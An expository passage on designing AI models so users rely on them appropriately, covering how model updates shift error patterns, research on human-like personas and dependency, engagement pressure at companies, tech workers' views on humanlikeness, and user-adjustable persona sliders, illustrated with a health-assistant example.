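A model update can make users' decisions worse even when it makes the assistant more accurate. Suppose users have learned to reject answers about photographs and accept the rest, and so make 85 sound decisions in 100. An update then raises the number of correct photo answers from 10 to 22 out of 25, but lowers the number of correct answers about medicine clashes from 23 to 20. The assistant now gets 89 questions right, up from 80. Users who keep their old habit make only 70 sound decisions, because they reject 22 correct photo answers and accept 8 wrong answers to other questions.

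Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, recommend that designers put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy. They cite research in which people could compensate for systematic errors but not for random ones. The recommendation is too strong as a general rule, since an error in a dose calculator should be fixed even if it is predictable. But the research is a good reason to tell users when an update has changed what the assistant is bad at.

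How people rely on the assistant can also change over weeks of use. If the same users' d′ has risen by the second test, they have learned something about where the assistant fails. If d′ is the same and c has fallen, they have only become more willing to accept its answers. Vasiliu and Guarese suggest starting beginners with a human-like persona and reducing the human-like cues as they gain experience. Some experienced operators in their trial preferred shorter, plainer instructions, but nobody has shown that reducing the cues this way improves reliance.

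### Design principles and commercial pressure

Zhu and colleagues drew 14 design principles from 106 papers published since 2019. These include briefing users on what a system can and can't do before they start, fitting human-likeness to the task, and preventing unhealthy dependency. Many of the papers predate current language models, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the principles describe how people relate to a system, whatever technology is behind it. That is convincing for a principle such as setting accurate expectations, though what the briefing should say depends entirely on the current model.

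Three evaluators then used nine AI products, first as new users and then as returning ones, and rated them from −2 (violates the principle) to +2 (follows it). ChatGPT had the highest average, 1.14, and Character.ai, which offers companion characters, had the lowest, −0.36. Across all nine products, the principle of preventing dependency scored −1.22. These ratings are expert opinions, not measurements of effects on users. Zhu and colleagues warn that features that increase engagement, such as strong social cues and a companion-like role, can also make vulnerable users more vulnerable.

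A company that tracks engagement may therefore prefer the wrong design. Dr Hale's users accept 84 answers in 100. If the system hedged based on a good error check, they would accept about 70 and make far fewer mistakes, but a dashboard that counted accepted answers would show a decline. One safeguard is to set the pass mark before the test, such as the highest acceptable F for questions about doses, and keep to it regardless of the engagement figures.

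Company staff may also lack the guidance to resist such pressure. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups in October and November 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, product managers, user-experience researchers and policy analysts. Only four of the participants had helped train models.

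They disagreed about what "humanlike" meant. Some thought of back-and-forth conversation, others of sophisticated tasks or humour. One content manager thought ChatGPT's habitual comma errors made it seem more human. An engineer questioned how anyone could write guidelines for a human-like AI, asking "how can you even define what it is to be human?" If a team agrees to make its assistant "less humanlike", its members may therefore have different changes in mind. Listing specific cues, as in step 2, avoids this problem.

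Workers also described pressure to adopt generative AI with few rules about how to use it. One user-experience worker had to cite the company's own research to show superiors that there was little user demand for human-like output. An engineer pointed out that guidelines written for one version of a model might not apply to the next. Some companies have probably written better guidance since the focus groups took place three years ago, but the engineer's point about new versions is, if anything, more relevant now.

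People in different jobs noticed different dangers. Policy analysts made 27 of the 35 comments about abuse and fraud, while communications staff and writers talked most about factual errors. Díaz and colleagues note that engineers usually design the evaluations, so dangers that only other staff notice may go untested. For the health assistant, a pharmacist and someone who answers patients' complaints should help list what the cues imply.

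### Letting users adjust the persona

Some designers leave the choice of persona partly to the user. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used eight sliders to adjust the personality of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. They talked to it about stress, a nightmare and a difficult team project, and could move one slider after each exchange.

People wanted different personas, so a single fixed one would have disappointed many of them. In the conversation about stress, 47% ended up with a warm, lively partner, while 38% chose a calm assistant that was helpful but low on most other traits.

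Before the study, participants rated their trust in automated systems in general at 3.57 out of 5. They later rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues interpret the difference as an increase in trust from using the chatbot. But no comparison group used a chatbot with a fixed personality, so the sliders may not have affected trust. People may also trust a pleasant chatbot more than they trust automation in general. The study didn't test whether participants accepted wrong answers.

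Sliders make the persona harder to test because eight sliders with five positions each allow 390,625 combinations. Several participants asked for ready-made personalities, and a designer who offered four or five of these could run the reliance test on each.

Xiao and colleagues also favour adjustable cues and want users to be able to override the system's choices. This is reasonable for cues that affect only comfort, such as humour, emojis or vocal pitch, but riskier for cues that warn of possible errors. A patient who finds hedges irritating might set the health assistant to "confident", and it would then report a doubtful pill count in the same words as a reliable one. The designer could let patients adjust how cheerful or curt Dr Hale is, but not let them change the warning about pill counts.
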